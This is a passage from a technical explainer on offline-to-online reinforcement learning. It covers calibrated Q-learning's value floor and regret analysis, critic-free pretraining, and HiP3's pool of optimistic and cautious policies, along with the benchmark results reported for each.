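*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern with conservative Q-learning, where performance dropped while the values jumped to a realistic scale. Its remedy is to put a floor under the learned values. A Q-function is calibrated if, in every recorded state, its average over the learned policy's actions is at least the value V^μ of a reference policy μ. The reference is the behavior policy, because the recorded runs already show its returns.

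Conservative Q-learning pushes down Q(s,a) for the learned policy's actions. Calibrated Q-learning changes one line of code to push down the larger of Q(s,a) and V^μ(s), the value of the reference policy. The push therefore stops once Q(s,a) falls below V^μ(s). The resulting estimate is meant to lie between the values of the reference policy and the learned policy.

This is possible only if the learned policy is at least as good as the reference. In the factory, the policy that generated the log has a value of about 20, and the never-repair policy has a value of 10. With the floor, a calibrated estimate for the never-repair policy would be about 20 or more, so it would no longer be a lower bound.

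Nakamoto and colleagues explain the tradeoff by splitting the regret of each online round into two parts:

(V* − highest Q-value) + (highest Q-value − value of the current policy)

If V* is 10, the estimate is 7 and the policy's true value is 8, the regret is 2, which is the sum of V* minus the estimate (3) and the estimate minus the true value (−1). Conservatism keeps the second part small, and the floor on the estimate limits the first. The regret bound with calibration improves on an older bound for a method without it when the reference policy is close to optimal, but not when the reference policy is poor.

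Online training raised the average score on 11 robot tasks from 44 to 90 with calibrated Q-learning and from 42 to 71 with conservative Q-learning. Calibrated Q-learning had the best final score on 9 tasks. Its average regret was 0.22, compared with 0.41 for conservative Q-learning, on a scale where 1 is the worst. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the score rose from 79 to 99 with calibrated Q-learning but fell from 55 to 13 with conservative Q-learning. The floor made little difference on a maze dataset with broad coverage, because the conservative estimates there were already above the reference values.

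A more radical option is to discard the offline Q-function. In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train only a policy offline, by imitating the data. Before online learning starts, they train a new Q-function on the offline data for about 0.5% of the total training steps. Across four algorithms and eight groups of robot tasks, this matched or improved on keeping the offline Q-function. On one puzzle task, it raised one algorithm's success rate from less than 0.4 to about 0.7. On three simpler groups of tasks, the results were mostly similar. Li and colleagues did not test calibrated Q-learning as a base algorithm, so their results do not show whether a floor would have closed the gap.

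Their explanation is that an offline Q-function reflects the old data and stops matching the policy as the policy improves. Envelopes for Q* avoid this problem because Q* does not depend on the learner's current policy. The envelopes can still become invalid if the environment changes.

### Optimistic and cautious policies side by side

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines such changes. Its method, HiP3, learns a model of the environment from the log and uses that model to train two Q-functions. One estimates total predicted reward, and the other estimates total certainty, where each step contributes exp(−u/1.5) and u is the model's uncertainty about that step.

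HiP3 then trains a pool of policies that balance the two totals differently. The most cautious policy earned the most reward on the original task, but the most optimistic one did when the environment's dynamics and rewards changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings.

Most model-based methods subtract a fixed multiple of the uncertainty from the reward, so someone has to decide how to weigh reward against uncertainty before seeing the online task. HiP3 instead keeps a pool of policies and chooses one at every online step based on the current state, favoring policies it has rarely tried in similar states. It then continues to train the chosen policy. On the D4RL robot benchmark, HiP3 had the highest average performance on both the original and the changed tasks.

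HiP3's two estimates are not envelopes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy whose steps all have an uncertainty of 1 gets a certainty total of about 51 out of 100, but that total is not tied to how far the predicted reward could be from the true one. The estimates can guide exploration, but neither can rule out an action or bound a policy's value.
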